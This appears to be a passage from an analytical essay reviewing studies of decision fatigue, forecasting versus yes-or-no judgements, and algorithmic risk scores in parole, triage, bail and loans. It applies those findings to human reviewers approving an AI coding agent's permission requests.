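Defenders of Roy Baumeister's "strength model" of self-control did not accept this test of it. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs titled their commentary "Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications". A null result with one pair of tasks leaves open the possibility that other tasks could be more draining. Hagger and Chatzisarantis conceded that their study was only one source of evidence and called for replications with other kinds of task, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project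 Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*.

Dang, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, then tested a more promising pair of tasks. People first did the Stroop task, in which they name the ink colour of words that spell other colours, and then had to look away from a flash on a screen instead of towards it. An earlier experiment with these tasks had found a medium-sized effect. Twelve laboratories repeated it with 1,775 people and found a statistically significant *d* of 0.10, which rose to 0.16 when Dang and colleagues left out participants who might have been responding at random. These results support the defenders' claim that depletion exists, but an effect of 0.16 is about a twelfth of the size needed to explain the parole rulings.

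### Nurses at the end of a shift

Laboratory tasks are short, and tiny effects could build up over a working day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, looked for such effects among the nurses who answer 1177, Sweden's medical advice line. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". The researchers developed their method on 203,100 earlier ratings, and a journal accepted their plan before they could see any new data. They then applied the method to a new set of 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses.

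The main comparison used the afternoon hours when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls on average, while those on the afternoon shift had worked little more than half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took callers from the same queue in nearly random order, so a difference in their ratings should come from the nurses rather than the patients. A second comparison looked at calls just before and just after a break during busy stretches of work. The rules for choosing comparable calls were strict, and the urgency tests used 9,648 calls for the first comparison and 3,794 for the second.

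If tired people save effort, we would expect them to rate more callers as urgent, because that is safe and spares further questions, and to give their usual rating for that type of complaint more often.

| Comparison | Change in urgency rating when tired, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Odds of giving the usual rating when tired, relative to when fresh (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start of shift | +0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) |
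| Before a break against after it | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |

Based on the study's intervals, urgency ratings probably rose by no more than 0.1 standard deviations at the end of a shift, or about 0.15 of a point on the scale. The share of calls that got the nurse's usual rating might have risen from about 48%, but probably to no more than 53%. The researchers had planned to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They chose that size because it was half the effect found in an orthopaedic clinic, where surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last.

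Andersson and colleagues also report that the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. This ratio is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the predicted effect was defined so broadly that a ten-point shift would be unremarkable on a scale with only five steps. If the predicted effects had been around 0.2 standard deviations, the end-of-shift result for urgency would barely favor either hypothesis. The study therefore makes a large effect very unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

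The study also did not check whether the ratings were right. A nurse could make more mistakes late in the day, some too high and some too low, and still give the same average urgency rating. Only the test of usual ratings had some chance of detecting this. The nurses also used decision-support software, which may have kept their ratings steady.

### Why the reviews look more favourable

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) found more support for decision fatigue in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*. They reviewed 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative, and found significant effects in 45% of the cases that tested for decision fatigue. If decisions didn't change over a working day, about 5% of well-run tests would be significant. Decisions evidently do change over the day in many clinics, but researchers disagree about why.

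The Swedish data show how both findings can be correct. Nurses gave the top urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Different people call at midnight, when ordinary clinics are closed, so the rise is weak evidence about the nurses. Many studies of decision fatigue go no further than a pattern like this. The Swedish researchers also compared tired and fresh nurses answering the same queue, and found hardly any difference.

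A study of more than two million visits to Israeli military clinics has the same weakness. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m., while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. The researchers attribute both trends to fatigue, but soldiers who wake up ill may come early. The researchers also tracked antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections, because earlier research had found them sensitive to fatigue, but these showed no consistent trend.

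The theory also doesn't specify which decision tired people should favor. Tired judges supposedly say no, tired nurses send more people to a doctor, and a tired user of a coding agent would presumably click "Approve". Researchers can call any of these the easy option after seeing the result. If they can choose among several outcomes and haven't fixed a prediction in advance, they can fairly often find a pattern that fits. Maier and colleagues themselves complain that studies define decision fatigue inconsistently and measure it poorly.

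The sharpest disagreement is between studies of telephone nurses in Scotland and Sweden. Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's NHS 24 helpline. The cautious decision, referring the caller to another health professional the same day, became 49% more likely on average between the end of one break and the start of the next. They found no significant link with the number of calls or hours since the shift began, so if the effect is real, a short rest removes it. The Swedish break comparison found a slight difference in the opposite direction. It deserves more weight because its researchers chose the outcome in advance, although they had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, and some of those gaps may have been paperwork.

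Few of these studies measure whether people make more mistakes, which is what matters most for oversight. A review by Perry and colleagues, cited in *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* (Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues, 2026), found that only about a quarter of studies of decision fatigue in healthcare compare decisions with a quality standard set in advance. The rest rely mainly on patterns of choice or on how tired people say they feel.

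### Fatigue, habituation, boredom and time pressure

Reviewers can get worse during a session without being tired, through habituation, boredom or time pressure. Habituated reviewers respond less to a signal because it keeps arriving without consequence. Boredom comes from work that demands too little, and time pressure from a queue that moves faster than the reviewer can read. All three could lower the catch rate, but changing the question reviewers are asked would affect each differently.

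| Cause | Errors rise with | Effect of a rest break | Likely effect of asking for a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Hours of effort, whether or not the cases were harmless | Accuracy recovers | Little benefit, and possibly more fatigue if forecasting takes more effort |
| Habituation | The number of harmless prompts seen | Little recovery while the prompts stay the same | A benefit that fades as the new prompt becomes familiar |
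| Boredom | Slow, uniform work | Some relief | A benefit if reviewers find forecasting more interesting, for example because they see their scores |
| Time pressure | The number of cases per hour | None if the queue keeps growing | Harm, if each answer takes longer |

The nurse study is relevant to only the first row. About 16% of the rated calls got the highest rating, so a nurse would hear three or four emergencies in a typical shift of 21 calls, not a run of 50 harmless ones like the prompts Anthropic's testers saw. The testers also presumably needed far less than 6.5 hours to get through 50 prompts. If nurses barely change over most of a working day, tiredness is a weak explanation for a steep fall within one coding session, and habituation or a growing expectation of harmless prompts is more plausible. The comparison is loose, though, because trained nurses have more reason to stay careful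 than people paid to finish a coding study.

Habituation would make prediction questions look better in a short trial than in long-term use, because people read any unfamiliar prompt at first. Developers' first-day results would partly reflect novelty, so the important figure would be the catch rate some weeks later.

Some evidence suggests that too little work is unpleasant as well. Hieber and colleagues shadowed five intensive-care doctors through 38 twelve-hour shifts and counted 17,953 decisions, about 470 per shift. Averaged over all shifts, the doctors' fatigue, sleepiness and mood hardly changed between morning and evening, but mood was worst on shifts with few decisions at an even pace. This finding is tentative, because there were only five such shifts and part of the result disappeared under a different statistical method. Someone overseeing an AI agent works under similar conditions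 if the agent asks for permission at regular intervals and its requests are nearly always justified.

Prediction questions could still have one advantage when reviewers are tired. If the parole judges did tire, they may have turned to rejection partly because a favourable ruling took two minutes longer and about 40 more words to write. For users of a coding agent, refusing a command can be more work than approving it, because they may have to explain what the agent should do instead. A tired reviewer might recognise the danger and approve anyway to avoid that work. Typing "40%" takes no more effort than typing "2%", so a prediction question removes this temptation if a rule then issues the verdict and someone else deals with the consequences. The temptation remains if the reviewer has to fill in a follow-up form after every high number.

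### Whether predicting is less tiring

Financial analysts are the closest thing to a test of whether decision fatigue affects forecasters, because forecasting company earnings is a large part of their job. Hirshleifer, Levi, Lourie and Teoh published *Decision fatigue and heuristic analyst forecasts* in 2019, and in 2024 Jiao published a paper on how analysts manage such fatigue. Andersson and colleagues summarise the findings in finance: analysts forecast less accurately and use more shortcuts, such as rounded numbers, as the workday goes on or after a series of hard decisions.

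This evidence measures the quality of decisions more directly than the parole study does, because earnings forecasts can be checked against the earnings a company later reports. The parole study could only show a change in how often people say yes. But fatigue may not be the cause of the fall in accuracy, because analysts have some choice over what they work on and when. If they leave obscure or difficult companies until last, their later forecasts will be worse even if they aren't tired. The Swedish helpline, by contrast, assigns callers more or less at random.

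Taken at face value, the analyst studies count against the fatigue argument for prediction questions, because they report the same kind of decline in forecasters that is supposed to come from making decisions. Rounding would be a particular problem on a permission prompt, because a reviewer who starts rounding to the nearest 5% will report a 7% risk as 5%, and a rule that rejects only above 5% will let the command through.

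If the analysts' decline is instead an artefact of the order in which they work, forecasting may not be tiring, but the evidence that deciding is tiring has the same flaw. The nurses rated urgency on a five-point scale, which is closer to a probability than to a yes or no, and their ratings stayed nearly constant from the start of a shift to the end. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants graded answers from reviewers all day, but it gives no reason to expect graded answers to deteriorate less than verdicts. Comparing the two would require people to do both kinds of work on the same cases, which neither the analysts nor the nurses did.

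The number of judgements may tire people more than the form they take. Among the intensive-care doctors, making 72 more decisions in a twelve-hour shift was associated with about 2 more points of fatigue in the evening, on a scale from 10 to 50. That figure is very rough because it comes from only five doctors. But a reviewer who receives 300 permission prompts has to make 300 judgements, whether they answer with a click or a percentage.

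## Re-arrest: the same people asked for a probability and for a yes or no

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), participants each assessed about 40 offenders. For each offender, they gave the probability of a re-arrest within three years of release, then answered yes or no to whether one had happened. Both answers are predictions, so the experiment compares two ways of asking for a prediction, and anyone who asks reviewers to predict outcomes has to choose between them. It doesn't test what happens when predictions replace decisions to approve or reject.

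### The experiment

The cases came from Pennsylvania's criminal courts. Participants saw a short description of each offender's age, sex, race, current charge and criminal record, and the instructions gave the base rate of re-arrest, 42%. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 1,400 people started, but some 900 failed a check on whether they were reading the descriptions, which left 531.

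For the first 14 offenders, participants worked alone and learned the outcome after each answer. For the next 25, they didn't learn the outcomes, but they saw a probability from an algorithm the researchers had trained on similar cases. About half the participants saw this estimate before answering. The others answered both questions first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

Participants earned $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $5 for their answers on those 25 cases. The bonus depended on the accuracy of the yes-or-no answer in 12 cases and on the Brier score of the probability in the other 13. To earn the most, they had to state the probability they believed and answer "yes" whenever it was above 50%.

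People took a median of 10 seconds per case to answer both questions, and an average of 15. That is closer to the pace of someone clearing permission prompts than to that of a judge. In a pilot that paid a flat $10 fee and had no attention checks, the median was 7 seconds on cases comparable to ones that took 11 in the main experiment.

### "Yes" at less than 50%

Only 172 of the 531 participants always answered "yes" when they put the probability of re-arrest above 50% and "no" when they put it below. Participants answered "yes" in 26% of the cases they put below 50%, and "no" in 9.1% of the cases they put above it. At stated probabilities of 40% to 49%, 44% of the answers were "yes". Most participants didn't apply a lower cut-off consistently either, so the same person could say "yes" at one probability and "no" at a higher one.

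Fogliato and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the mismatches: participants may have been bad with numbers, regarded a missed re-arrest as the worse error, answered carelessly, or misunderstood the slider they used to enter percentages. They consider the last unlikely. Carelessness probably played some part, because mismatches were more common among the fastest answers. Regarding a missed re-arrest as the worse error would explain why most mismatches went in one direction, but not why people were inconsistent with themselves. The pilot produced almost the same share of mismatches below 50%, although it paid nothing for accuracy and used ten broad bands instead of exact percentages.

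Experts can be inconsistent in the same way. *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* (Park, Windschitl and colleagues, 2023) cites research on oil exploration in which many industry experts gave a well less than a 30% chance of success and then forecast that it would succeed.

Fogliato's participants often answered "yes" when they put the probability below 50%, so people who review AI actions may catch more of the rare dangers with yes-or-no forecasts than with a strict 50% cut-off. But an organisation couldn't know what threshold its reviewers were applying, and it couldn't correct for a threshold that changes from case to case.

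### The same sensitivity with a different criterion

Fogliato and colleagues also converted the probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts, counting anything above 50% as a "yes" and leaving out answers of exactly 50%. They compared these forecasts with participants' actual yes-or-no answers. The *d′* values in the table are calculated from the two rates above them.

| | Actual yes-or-no answers | Probabilities cut at 50% |
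|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Re-arrests forecast correctly (hit rate) | 68.0% | 59.6% |
| "Yes" for offenders with no re-arrest (false-alarm rate) | 49.2% | 40.8% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Participants were equally poor at telling the two groups of offenders apart whether they gave a probability or a yes or no. They needed less evidence to say "yes" than to give a probability above 50%. The algorithm's *d′* was about 0.8.

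Another measure of sensitivity, the area under the curve (AUC), supports this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen offender who was re-arrested received a higher probability than a randomly chosen offender who wasn't, so guessing gives 50%. The participants' probabilities had an AUC of 62%. Under the model of two equally wide bell curves, the *d′* of their yes-or-no answers corresponds to an AUC of about 63%. Asking for a percentage therefore doesn't seem to have drawn out more knowledge than asking for a yes or no.

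Which set of answers is better depends on how bad a missed re-arrest is compared with a false alarm. Among 1,000 offenders, the yes-or-no answers would catch about 35 more re-arrests than the probabilities would with a 50% cut-off, but would add about 49 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed re-arrest is at least 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. But if it is twice as bad, the right cut-off for the probabilities is 33%, which would also catch more re-arrests than a 50% cut-off.

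Moving the cut-off afterwards could have helped these participants, because they predicted re-arrest for 59% of offenders and only 42% were re-arrested. Under the bell-curve model, people with the same sensitivity could have been right about 62% of the time by saying "yes" in only a quarter of cases.

The form of the answer also affects which racial bias a researcher would report. In the yes-or-no answers, the false-alarm rate was 61% for Black offenders and 47% for White offenders, which looks like bias against Black offenders. But among offenders given the same probability, Black offenders were re-arrested more often, so the probabilities overstated the risk of White offenders more. Both patterns can occur together because 51% of Black offenders were re-arrested, compared with 37% of White offenders. Those rates may reflect unequal policing, since the data record arrests rather than crimes.

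### How the algorithm changed each answer

Some participants answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate and again afterward. Their probabilities started an average of 18.8 percentage points away from the algorithm's and ended 13.3 points away. They changed their yes-or-no answers in only 10.2% of cases. Agreement between those answers and the algorithm's forecasts, converted to yes or no at a 50% cutoff, rose from 61.7% to 65.4%.

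Much of this contrast arises because people can move their estimates toward the algorithm's without having a reason to change their yes-or-no answers. Someone who lowers an estimate from 70% to 60%, for example, can still answer "yes". The screen also showed only the algorithm's probability, so participants had no yes-or-no forecast to copy. It is harder to explain why nearly a third of the changed yes-or-no answers went from agreeing with the algorithm to disagreeing with it.

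The revisions made the probabilities slightly better at ranking offenders, raising the AUC from 60.1% to 62.9%. The accuracy of the yes-or-no answers rose from 56.7% to 57.6%, but this increase was not statistically significant. If reviewers of AI actions see a risk score from an automated monitor, the score's influence could therefore be visible in their probabilities but barely noticeable in their yes-or-no answers. This could help detect automation bias when the monitor is wrong.

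People who saw the algorithm's estimate at once followed it less closely than people who answered first. Their final probabilities were an average of 16.1 points away from it. Accuracy was practically the same in both groups. Fogliato and colleagues speculate that people who had already given their own answer felt freer to accept help, while the others wanted to show they weren't just copying.

### A score that favours percentages

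Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed these data and reached a more favourable conclusion about probabilities. They reported that people were "better at the probability task than the decision task", the latter being their name for the yes-or-no forecast. To compare the two, they gave every answer the score

1 − (*a* − *θ*)²

where *θ* is 1 if a re-arrest happened and 0 if it didn't, and *a* is the participant's answer. For a probability, this is the Brier score turned upside down, so higher is better. For a yes-or-no answer, *a* is 1 or 0, so a correct forecast earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. The average score for yes-or-no answers is therefore just their accuracy.

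Scores for percentage forecasts and yes-or-no forecasts aren't comparable, even though they use the same formula. Someone who knows only the base rate and answers 42% every time scores 1 − 0.58² = 0.66 when a re-arrest happens and 1 − 0.42² = 0.82 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.76. If they have to answer yes or no, their best strategy is always to say "no", which scores an average of 0.58. Even someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.75, while the algorithm's yes-or-no forecasts, which were right 66% of the time, would score only 0.66.

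If a forecaster's probability matches the true frequency, the advantage of giving a percentage equals the square of the smaller of the two probabilities. Here that is 0.42², or about 0.18. If only 2% of cases were harmful, as in the earlier example of 1,000 agent actions, it would be 0.0004. The problem is therefore severe for re-arrest but would almost vanish in a test where harmful cases were as rare as they are in practice. It would return if an experimenter made half the test cases harmful to save time.

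The participants' bonuses, which averaged $3.37 out of $5, give a rough idea of how much of the reported difference comes from the scale. Given the participants' accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, that average implies a mean score of about 0.77 on the probability questions.

| | Yes-or-no score | Probability score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows only the base rate | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
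| Participants, with the algorithm's help | 0.58 | about 0.77 | about 0.19 |

Someone who ignored every description would show nearly all of the same gap, and would score about as well as the participants on both questions. The participants' AUC of 62% shows that they were somewhat able to tell higher-risk offenders from lower-risk ones, but they cancelled out this advantage by overestimating the risk and saying "yes" too often.

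### Whether the baselines solve the problem

Guo and colleagues compare scores with baselines, which could in principle remove the advantage of answering in percentages. They imagine a perfectly rational person who sees two recommendations for each case, the human's first answer and the algorithm's. The baseline is the score this person would get by always following whichever recommender is better overall. The benchmark is the score they would get by choosing the better recommendation in each case, as well as the available information allows. Expressing people's results as a share of the gap between baseline and benchmark would cancel any fixed advantage from answering in percentages.

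However, the paper's first argument for the finding is that raw scores were much higher on the probability task, a comparison with the flaw described above. The baseline would not have revealed that flaw, because it is the score of a human or an algorithm that has looked at the cases rather than of someone who knows only the base rate.

The second argument is sounder. With the algorithm's help, people scored higher than unaided humans on the probability task, but about the same on the yes-or-no task. Each comparison stays within one form of answer, so the scale's fixed advantage doesn't affect the result. But these comparisons measure how much people gained from the algorithm, not how well they forecast. The squared score also rewards changes that would never affect a decision. If half of a group of offenders are re-arrested, lowering everyone's estimate from 80% to 65% raises the average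 score from 0.66 to 0.73, but a rule with a 50% threshold would make the same decisions as before.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same research group, has a better method. It scores a probability by the payoff of the choice it implies, and its baseline is the best score available to someone who knows only how common each outcome is. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) also uses this kind of baseline, comparing people with an agent who ignores the information on the screen. For re-arrest, the baseline would be 0.76 for probabilities and 0.58 for yes-or-no answers, which would have made the problem obvious.

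When Wu, Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Kale and colleagues, participants' own decisions earned more than the decisions their probability estimates implied. Participants looked at charts of a fantasy sports team's predicted scores and decided whether to pay for a new player. They also estimated the chance that the team would score more with the player than without. This isn't strong evidence against probabilities, because participants earned nothing for good estimates, and they weren't asked to estimate the chance of winning, which determined the payoff. When the researchers corrected the estimates using how often each outcome had followed them, the decisions they implied earned considerably more, so people had taken in much of the information but reported it badly.

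### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the two forms of answer fairly, an experimenter would use the same cases for both and tell everyone how heavily each kind of error counts. The experimenter would then turn the probabilities into decisions at the threshold those weights imply and compare the weighted total of errors in each group. Comparing *d′* or ranking ability could show whether one group was also better at distinguishing people who would be re-arrested from those who wouldn't.

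Fogliato's comparison comes close to this when both errors are equally bad. The probabilities were 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the yes-or-no answers, compared with a gap of about 19 points on the squared score. The accuracy difference was not significant at the researchers' strict level of 0.001, though with thousands of answers it might be at the usual 0.05.

Another weakness is that every participant gave the probability first, which may have affected their yes-or-no answers. Testing this would require separate groups, each answering only one of the questions.

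Park and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, though to study wishful thinking rather than accuracy. In one, a coin toss assigned each of 269 students a team in a close basketball game, and they would get a candy bar if their team won. They watched a video of the game that stopped with ten seconds left. Of the students asked which team would win, 75% named their own, compared with 49% of those asked which team was more likely to win. Both groups chose between the same two teams, so the difference came from the wording and not from a finer scale.

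The researchers repeated the experiment with an obstacle race and added a third group, who rated the runners' chances on a six-point scale. Among people asked to predict the winner, 82% favoured their assigned runner, compared with 68% of those asked who was more likely to win and 65% of those who used the scale. The last two figures did not differ significantly. In a separate survey, people saw "Which team will win?" as more of an invitation to give a hunch than "Which team is more likely to win?"

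These results suggest that asking reviewers whether harm is more likely than not, instead of whether it will happen, would be an easy way to improve their yes-or-no forecasts. A developer who wants an agent to finish has a motive to hope that its next command is safe. But a candy bar is a small stake, and each experiment used a single contest, so the results show that bias fell but not how much accuracy improves. The new wording would also keep the 50% threshold.

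Feedback may also matter. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that people forecast re-arrest considerably less accurately in studies that didn't tell them the outcome after each case. Fogliato's participants were right about 57% of the time with or without feedback, but feedback helped them judge their own ability. The correlation between their guesses about their accuracy and their real accuracy was 0.49 with feedback and fell to about zero once it stopped, while their confidence rose.

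Even perfect forecasts of re-arrest would not reproduce judges' decisions. In the Pennsylvania data, courts incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although the two groups had almost equal re-arrest rates, at 47% and 45%. Judges were also weighing the seriousness of the offence, which the participants had no reason to consider when forecasting an arrest.

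## Bail and loans: when better predictions did not bring better decisions

Judges weigh more than the risk of re-arrest, so better forecasts may not improve their decisions much. Focusing on risk could even make decisions worse by pushing other concerns aside. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this with 2,140 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The experiment is relevant to prediction questions because asking a reviewer "How likely is this to cause harm?" also draws their attention to risk.

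### Two stages of a decision

Green and Chen divide a decision into two stages. People first estimate a risk, such as the chance that a defendant will skip trial or be arrested again. They then decide by weighing that risk against other concerns. For bail, these include the defendant's liberty and the hardship to the family. For government home-improvement loans, which serve people who can't get affordable loans from banks, they include fairness to poorer applicants and the stability of their neighbourhoods.

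Supporters of risk-scoring algorithms usually assume that a score improves people's estimates of risk without changing how much weight they give risk when they decide. Green and Chen suspected that a score also leads people to give risk more weight. Decisions alone can't show whether this happens. If people detain more defendants after seeing a score, they may think the defendants are more dangerous, or they may have become less willing to accept the same level of danger.

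The researchers therefore had to know how risky each case looked to the people deciding it. They didn't ask those people directly because they expected the question to make everyone think about risk, including people who hadn't seen an algorithm's risk estimate, which would have hidden the effect they were looking for. They assigned a quarter of the participants to predict and the rest to decide. Predictors estimated the risk in each of 40 cases as a percentage and could earn up to $1 on top of their $3 fee, depending on their Brier score. Deciders detained or released 30 defendants, or approved or rejected 30 loans, for a flat $3. Half of each group saw the algorithm's risk estimate, with no recommended decision. The researchers used the average prediction for each case, from about 18 people, to estimate how risky it looked to deciders with the same information.

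The experiment separated predicting from deciding to measure the effect of an algorithm's advice. It did not test whether people do better when asked to predict. Green and Chen assumed that asking for a prediction changes how people decide, which is the main worry here about prediction questions, but they designed their experiment to avoid that effect and so did not measure it.

### Better forecasts, similar decisions

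The table gives prediction quality as a Brier score turned upside down, so that 1 is perfect.

| | Bail, no algorithm | Bail, with algorithm | Loans, no algorithm | Loans, with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Prediction quality | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| "Accuracy" of decisions | 56.7% | 58.4% | 72.2% | 70.5% |

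Predictions and decisions about bail both improved slightly. Predictions about loans improved much more, and the predicted risk of default fell by over a third. But the people deciding on loans rejected about as many applicants as before, and their decisions became less "accurate".

Green and Chen then estimated how people responded to a given level of predicted risk. People who saw the algorithm were more cautious about loans at every level of risk. At a predicted risk of 30%, for example, the chance that they rejected a loan rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. On bail, they became more sensitive to differences in risk. The chance of detention fell from 28% to 22% for defendants with a predicted risk of 30%, and rose from 70% to 79% for those with a risk of 60%.

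The researchers simulated how these changes would affect decisions in more than 4,000 new cases of each kind. If the algorithm had changed only people's estimates, loan rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. Because it also changed how people weighed risk, simulated rejections were 23.2%. For bail, the change in weighing reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for White defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

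Participants don't seem to have noticed any of this. Those who had seen the algorithm expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

### Why "accuracy" is in quotation marks

Green and Chen counted a decision as accurate if it matched what later happened, as when a detained defendant had broken the terms of release or an approved borrower had repaid. They put the word in quotation marks because risk was only one of the things participants had to consider. Someone who knowingly accepts a 40% risk of default so that a poor family can repair its house hasn't necessarily made a mistake if the family doesn't repay.

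As with the 1,000 agent actions, approving everything would have beaten both groups of deciders, because 85% of the loan applicants in the sample repaid. A fall in "accuracy" could therefore mean only that people rejected more loans. The published rates suggest that the algorithm also didn't help deciders tell good borrowers from those who would default. They rejected about three in ten of the applicants who went on to default, with or without the algorithm, but the share of good borrowers they rejected rose from about 20% without it to 22% with it.

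The prediction quality score has a similar weakness. Someone who gave every loan applicant the same 15% risk would have scored 0.87, better than the 0.83 that predictors achieved with the algorithm's help. Most of the predictors' improvement probably came from overestimating risk less, since their average estimate moved much closer to the true default rate. Lower estimates should still lead to more approvals if people reject only applicants above a fixed level of risk, so the fact that approvals didn't rise needs an explanation.

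### Did people's priorities change?

Green and Chen attribute the result to the algorithm making deciders more averse to risk. But the algorithm may simply have influenced predictors more than deciders. Predictors could earn a bonus and answered on the same percentage scale as the algorithm, so they could copy its number, while deciders didn't enter a number at all. If deciders mostly kept their own impressions of the applicants, they would look more cautious than they were, because the researchers judged them against the predictors' lower estimates.

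Green and Chen reject this explanation. Almost half of the applicants whose predicted risk fell were rejected more often when deciders saw the algorithm. Green and Chen argue that the explanation would require the algorithm to have raised deciders' risk estimates for these applicants while lowering predictors', which is implausible. But each applicant received only about 40 decisions with the algorithm and 40 without, so chance would have raised the rejection rate for about half of the applicants even if deciders had ignored the algorithm.

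Deciders didn't completely ignore predicted risk, because when an applicant's predicted risk changed, their chance of rejection tended to change with it. Deciders may have been comparing applicants and rejecting those who looked worst. In that case, lower risk estimates for nearly everyone would change who got a loan but not how many did.

The bail result can also be explained without a change in priorities. People who see the same risk estimate may form more similar impressions of a defendant. The average prediction would then be closer to each person's own impression, so decisions would follow it more closely even if nobody cared more about risk. Green and Chen considered a related possibility, that the algorithm made people more confident, and found no change in the confidence participants reported. They also point out that risk would become a stronger factor in who is detained either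 way. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because a new rule for weighing risk can't correct a change in how people estimate it.

### Judges and a poor defendant

Professional judges' responses to risk information also suggest a change in priorities. In an experiment summarised in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges to sentence a man for a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions of the case. The man was either relatively poor (a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school) or relatively affluent (a computer technician with a degree). Half of the versions included risk assessment results, which were the same for both men.

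| | Poor defendant incarcerated | Affluent defendant incarcerated |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient toward the poor man without the risk information and harsher with it. The average incarceration rate stayed at about 53%, so a court looking only at its overall figures would have seen no effect.

The researchers' explanation is that poverty can make a past crime seem less blameworthy and a future crime seem more likely, and that the risk assessment drew attention to the future. With only about 85 judges per version, each percentage has a margin of error of around ten points, but chance doesn't easily explain a reversal this large. The researchers chose a borderline case that left judges a lot of discretion, and they warn that the effect may be weaker in real courtrooms.

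This experiment recorded the judges' sentences but not their own estimates of risk, which is the problem Green and Chen set out to solve. The judges may have come to care less about blame, or they may have read the same risk score as more alarming when the defendant was poor. Asking them for a prediction would not fix the second problem, because the bias would already be in their forecast.

### Would a separate threshold solve the problem?

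Supporters of prediction questions can reply that reviewers who only estimate the chance of harm should think only about risk, because the organisation has already taken other values into account in its threshold.

Green and Chen's simulations roughly test this reply by estimating what would happen if the algorithm improved people's estimates while the weight given to risk stayed fixed. The loan results support the reply well, with rejections falling by 7.3 points and "accuracy" rising from 70.8% to 75.6%. For bail, fixing the weight prevents the racial gap from widening, but it also increases detention for both groups and lowers "accuracy" from 60.4% to 57.7%.

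But a threshold would go further than fixing the weight. Participants without the algorithm detained 28% of defendants with a predicted risk of 30%, and 70% of those at 60%. A rule with a 50% threshold would release everyone in the first group and detain everyone in the second. That is an extreme form of the sensitivity to risk that widened the racial gap in the experiment. Participants gave Black defendants higher risk estimates on average, so the rule might widen the gap more than the algorithm did.

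A single threshold also can't suit every defendant. If wrongly jailing a parent of young children is twice as bad as wrongly jailing anyone else, a threshold of 50% should rise to 67% for these parents. The organisation can write that into its rules, but it can't foresee everything a conscientious judge would consider, so reviewers would need a way to report other considerations without misstating the probability.

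The reply is most convincing where the law lets decision-makers consider few values besides the predicted outcome. *Man and machine* describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail judges who could legally consider only the risk of flight or re-arrest. These judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. In the researchers' simulations, following an algorithm's ranking could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

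Judges' standards can also shift for reasons unrelated to the case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. A threshold set in advance would not change with elections.

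But the threshold is separate only if the reviewer has no part in the final decision. If a rule turns the forecast into a recommendation that a person can still override, the recommendation may affect how that person weighs the options. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the algorithm's predictions hadn't changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less harmful to the judge, who can share the blame for them. Someone overseeing a coding agent might likewise approve a command more readily if the company's rule had already labelled it acceptable.

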